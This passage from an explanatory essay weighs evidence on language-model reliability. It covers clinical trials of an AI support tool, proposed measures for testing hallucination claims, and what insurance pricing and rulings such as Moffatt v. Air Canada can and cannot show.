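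After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large harm is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not establish whether there is a modest benefit. As in the first study, the notes were better with the tool. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 4% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

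The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospitalizations and deaths to the tool. But by the rule of three, zero such cases among 4,693 patients is still compatible with a serious harm rate as high as about one in 1,600. According to the trial's report, the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and finding modest differences in them could take more than 100,000 patients.

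The two studies give buyers reason to distrust any claim that rests only on rated errors. Those errors fell in the first study, but neither study found a measurable benefit to patients. The studies also show that a model can make fairly frequent mistakes without making patients worse off on average, if trained people decide what to do with its advice.

### Predictions that would decide the matter

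Optimists such as Kalai and colleagues and critics such as Marcus expect different results from tests like these. To make the results count, both sides would have to agree on the measures beforehand. They would also have to run each test on the model alone and again on the complete product with search and checking programs, since Marcus's claim concerns models on their own. The thresholds here are suggestions:

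| Measure | Result that favors the optimists | Result that favors the critics | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among answers at 80% coverage, on the same secret questions, over four model generations | Halves with each generation | Stays above 1% for two generations while accuracy rises | Accuracy and guess rates, but at varying coverage |
| Share of questions about rarely documented facts answered wrongly, as training compute grows | Falls steadily, through knowledge or abstention | Barely changes | Older results for models with public training text |
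| Share of one model's errors that another company's model accepts as true | Falls below 10% | Stays above 50% | Overlap on multiple-choice tests |
| Serious undetected errors per 10,000 answers in audited workplaces | Falls below the rate in work by staff alone | Stays above it while test scores improve | Isolated audits, such as Penda's |

For the first measure, the model should answer every question and state its confidence, and the tester should count only the 80% of answers it is most confident in. This test needs more answers as models improve. Reliably distinguishing an error rate of 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700 answers per model, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes about 47,000.

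The second measure counts wrong answers instead of right ones because both sides accept that a model can't have learned facts that weren't in its training text. They disagree about whether it will decline to answer questions about those facts or answer them wrongly. Leading developers don't publish their training text or how much computing they use, so outsiders can't run this test on the best models. A developer could run it by adding invented facts to the training text, some once and others a hundred times, and asking the model about them after training.

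Testers need to check shared errors before counting them. When two good models give the same answer and it is marked wrong, the answer key may be wrong, or both models may have repeated a mistake from a popular website. The second case would be a problem with the training text, not with the design of language models.

The last measure matters most to a hospital, but it is the weakest test of the theories because undetected errors can fall when doctors check more carefully. Auditors should therefore record the error rate before and after the normal checks. The Penda panel's figures work out to about 460 pieces of harmful advice in final notes per 10,000 records, from a model released in 2024. Repeating that audit with a current model and the same reviewers would be very informative.

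### Insurance terms and court rulings

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, but their prices reflect more than a model's reliability. If an insurer charges a hospital $10,000 a year to cover up to $5 million in claims over AI errors, it presumably expects to pay the full amount less than once in 500 years. That expectation depends on the model's error rate, how often doctors catch the errors, how many injured patients sue, and which claims the policy excludes. The price could be low because the model is accurate, or because patients rarely find out that a model contributed to their injury.

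A refusal to insure is equally hard to interpret. An insurer can absorb scattered mistakes at many hospitals, but one faulty update could produce claims from all of them at once. The insurer might therefore exclude AI errors even if it thought the model was better than the average doctor. Claims data have a similar weakness in the debate about driverless cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message by a safety engineer, criticizes comparisons that count only paid insurance claims.

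Court rulings are even weaker evidence, because a judge decides who must pay for one mistake and doesn't need to know how many answers were right. Many disputes are settled privately, and the rest may take years. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. The customer had used the chatbot in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the airline's chatbot probably wasn't the kind of language model people argue about now.

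Legal rulings and insurance terms affect how carefully companies test their products. An insurer could require customers to log every answer the model gives and submit to random audits. The insurer would then have the error rates that buyers need, though it might prefer to keep them from its competitors.
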